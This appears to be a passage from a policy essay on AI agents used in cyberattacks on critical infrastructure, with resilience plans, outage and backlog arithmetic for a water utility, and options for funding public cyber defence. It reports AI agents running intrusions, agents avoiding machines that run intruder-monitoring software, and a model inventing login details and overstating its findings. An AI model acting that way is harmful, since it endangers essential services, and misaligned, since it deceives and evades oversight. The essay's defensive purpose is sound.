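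Criminals use the same methods. Breached.Company describes an extortion campaign in August 2025 against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one attacker seeking money used AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) relays a warning from India's computer emergency team about attacks that abuse trusted business procedures.

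Research demonstrations can be mistaken for crimes. In August 2025, the security company ESET reported the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Tests can also cause real harm, and OpenAI's agents did damage at Hugging Face during what was meant to be a test.

In some cases, nobody knows who the attacker was. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and two of those succeeded. The agents got into the victims' IT systems but caused no major disruption, so these cases don't show that an agent can take control of a pump or a power station.

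### How much of the work did the AI do?

| Case | The AI's share | What people still did | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | 80–90% | Chose the targets and approved a few main decisions | Anthropic |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | No percentage given | Directed a hierarchy of agents | CrowdStrike |
| Attacks with ARTEX and similar tools, 2026 | Many steps, from finding a way in to stealing data | Chose the targets and supervised | FBI |
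| Attacks aimed at French websites, 2026 | Every stage of the intrusion | Set up the system | Google |

The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* and Murray's (2025) *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* both report that experts were sceptical. Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could check, and it acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or overstated its findings. Later reports from other companies and several governments make the general account much more believable, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the percentage. It also measures only the share of tasks, and a person who makes just a few decisions in a campaign may still determine whom it harms.

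The case Google reported is the strongest evidence of an attack without human direction. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that finds flaws by comparing popular software before and after a security update, then writes an attack and runs it. A configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter access keys, so a person set the system up. Google didn't link the attack to a named group or state.

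Attacks using AI agents have developed quickly. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in April 2026, Google had not yet widely observed mass attacks run entirely by agents. By late November, Italy's incident response team had seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

The attackers mostly use old methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found these attacks exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and believes basic good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, but only if an organisation is monitoring its systems. Microsoft found that another Chinese group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than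 three hours after first targeting it. At that speed, an attack that begins at 11 p.m. could be over long before the security team arrives in the morning.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

Installing updates is basic good practice, but it is often impossible for the controllers that run pumps, valves and turbines. According to NIST's guidance for industrial systems, they typically last 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. Many run day and night, and an update may require a shutdown or a new safety certificate. Sometimes the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or gone out of business.

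Some weaknesses in industrial equipment are part of its design. Modbus, a common communication protocol for industrial controllers, dates from 1979 and has no way to check who sent a command, so anyone who can reach such a controller over the network can operate it. In 2022, the security company Forescout listed 56 flaws in equipment from ten manufacturers and traced them to insecure design.

Attackers have used weaknesses like these without AI. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The same group broke into at least 75 such devices, many of which were connected to the internet and used the default password, 1111. Aliquippa's staff switched the station to manual operation, and the water kept flowing.

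AI agents can search for devices like this more cheaply and thoroughly than people can. Trent reports that Vapor Panda's agents avoided computers with software that monitors for intruders. Old controllers usually can't run such software, so they could be attractive targets for agents that have learned to avoid it.

### Many services, few providers

Essential services increasingly depend on a handful of cloud and model companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell roughly three-fifths of the world's cloud infrastructure services. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that managed internet addresses for one Amazon database service in Virginia spread to other services in the same region. It disrupted several British banks and the UK tax authority's website, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

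A second AI provider may not help during an outage if both providers depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users because both relied on Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, but the cause was that a file used by its bot-detection system had grown beyond a built-in limit and crashed the company's software.

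Suppose two model providers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If they also share a network company that is down 0.1% of the time, its outages add nearly nine hours. A buyer should ask what a second provider depends on before paying for it as a fallback.

### A water company's plan

A regional water company might use AI to answer 5,000 customer requests a day, and older controllers to run its pumps. It could prepare in five steps.

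1. **Map the dependencies.** List each service that uses AI, then the model, the cloud company and the network company behind it. Software bought for another purpose may also call a model, so block the model providers' addresses for an hour on a quiet day and see what stops working.
2. **Separate the control systems.** Put the controllers on their own network, with no route from the internet, office computers or AI assistants. Readings can leave through a data diode. An AI system may analyse them and suggest a change, but an operator should check it and enter it at the controls.
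3. **Keep a fallback.** Staff need paper procedures, printed phone numbers and valves they can turn by hand. For customer requests, the company can arrange a second model provider that uses a different cloud and network, or run a smaller model on its own computers. It also needs backups that an intruder on the main network can't reach.
4. **Rehearse.** Switch off the AI for a full working day at least twice a year and count how many requests staff complete. Rebuild one important system from backups, and run a pumping station by hand during a night shift.
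5. **Set recovery times.** Decide how long each service can be down and compare that with the time measured in the rehearsal.

| Service | Longest acceptable interruption | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping and water treatment | Minutes | Manual operation |
| Reports of burst pipes or no water | 1 hour | Staff on a separate phone line |
| Billing questions | 5 days | A queue and a notice on the website |

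These times are only examples. If restoring burst-pipe reports takes four hours in a rehearsal, the company must improve the fallback or admit that it can't meet the one-hour limit.

The duty operator should also have written permission to disconnect the office network at night without calling a manager. Attackers may need less than three hours, so waiting for approval could leave the company too late to stop them. A false alarm would interrupt billing and email, which is acceptable if the pumps run separately.

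### How a backlog grows

Suppose staff can handle 1,200 of the 5,000 daily requests without AI. Each day of failure then adds 3,800 requests to the backlog. Once the AI returns, the company still has to deal with each day's new requests, so only its spare capacity reduces the backlog. If the failure lasts D days and normal capacity is C requests a day, clearing the backlog takes

3,800 × D / (C − 5,000) days.

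| Length of failure | Backlog | Days to clear at 5,500 a day | Days to clear at 6,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 2,375 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 days | 11,400 | 23 | 11 |
| 10 days | 38,000 | 76 | 38 |

At the lower capacity, a failure as long as the Commission's would leave the company behind on requests for more than two months. A second model that could handle 3,000 requests a day would cut the daily backlog from 3,800 to 800.

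Staff also need to know which requests are urgent. If 500 a day are urgent, 1,200 places are more than enough, but the AI may have been doing the sorting. Reading all 5,000 requests to sort them, at ten seconds each, would take about 14 hours of staff time a day. A separate phone line for emergencies would avoid much of this work.

The capacity to handle 1,200 requests a day without AI will probably fall if nobody practises, because experienced staff leave and their replacements may never have handled a request without it. If capacity drops to 600, each day of failure adds 4,400 requests to the backlog. The company will discover the drop only in a rehearsal or a real emergency.

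### Who helps when an operator can't cope?

A small utility may have one person looking after all its computers, so it depends on outside help. In the US, much of that help has come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since President Trump took office. The acting director planned to hire 300. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). If CISA started with about 3,200 people, made all 300 hires and then lost another 900, it would have about half its original staff.

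The effect of the cuts so far is unclear. *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes one senator's attempt to find out, and other members of Congress have asked the government's audit office to investigate. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving agentic frameworks but hasn't said how many, so outsiders can't compare its workload with its staffing.

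Britain's capacity is even harder to judge, because the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the government publishes one combined budget for its intelligence agencies. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's head expects many more. The NCSC's French counterpart, ANSSI, has more than 600 staff.

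Operators also warn each other through information-sharing bodies. The main one for US states and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on the poorest members. The 2015 US law on sharing threat information also lapsed for about six weeks that autumn. The EU's NIS2 directive, by contrast, requires operators of essential services to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Spain's first report of a breach by an AI agent was made under data protection law instead, so a national agency may need to collect warnings from several regulators.

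Small operators' most urgent needs are often simple. In 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements, and some still used default passwords. Such a utility needs someone to change its passwords more urgently than it needs a powerful model. The US has about 50,000 community water systems. If CISA's 300 new employees each visited one system a week and did nothing else, they would need more than three years to reach them all.

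Strong models can still help, mostly through suppliers. A rural hospital doesn't write the software in its scanners, so it benefits when the manufacturer can use a model like Mythos to find flaws. The hospital could also use a model to read its logs at night, but it shouldn't rely on one to run its defence, as the NCSC's David Chismon has warned that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough.

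### Paying for public defence

Suppose a government wants one security specialist for every 50 small water systems. For 50,000 systems, that means 1,000 people. At $150,000 each, the cost is $150 million a year, or $3,000 per system.

General taxation is the simplest way to pay for permanent staff, because everyone uses essential services. But a new government can cut the money within months, as CISA's record shows.

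A levy on AI companies would make them pay for some of the risk they create. A charge of 0.2% on $75 billion of revenue would raise the $150 million. The US already charges telecoms companies to subsidise connections for rural hospitals. However, the levy would not cover many of the models that attackers use. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists the Chinese model DeepSeek among those the group uses, and a US levy may not reach its maker. Companies that pay the levy could also pass the cost on to customers, including the utilities.

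Governments can also write conditions into contracts, such as requiring an AI supplier to give small hospitals the same security tools that a large agency gets. This requires no new tax, but it provides only the tools, so each hospital must still find someone who can use them.

Philanthropy can start fastest. Microsoft offers free and discounted security products to rural US hospitals, and a project at the hacker conference DEF CON has matched volunteers with a handful of small water utilities. Volunteers can test an idea, but a utility can't count on them to be available at all hours. On balance, taxes should pay for the permanent staff, and a levy on AI companies should only supplement that budget, so that the staff are still funded if those companies have a bad year.

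### One coordinator or many defenders?

The best argument for central coordination is that one organisation rarely sees a whole campaign. Suppose an attacker targets 200 organisations, and each has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the attack. If these chances are independent, a central agency has an 87% chance of receiving at least one report, which it can then use to warn the others. Coordination also makes better use of scarce specialists, since 50 utilities can share one.

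But a central agency can fail too, and all its users then lose its help at once. The cuts to CISA affect every state that relied on it. Clark and Mannix report that some officials fear the president has compromised the agency, and companies that share this fear may stop sending it reports. Local defenders also know things that a national agency can't, such as which valve keeps a hospital supplied when a pumping station stops.

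The 87% disappears if nobody at the 200 organisations can notice an attack, so money for a national agency is partly wasted unless its members have competent staff. Without a coordinator, independent defenders may each have to discover the same attack alone. A reasonable division is for the national agency to collect reports, issue warnings and send specialists in an emergency, while each operator can disconnect, work by hand and restore its own systems without permission. National exercises should include a day when the central agency is offline.
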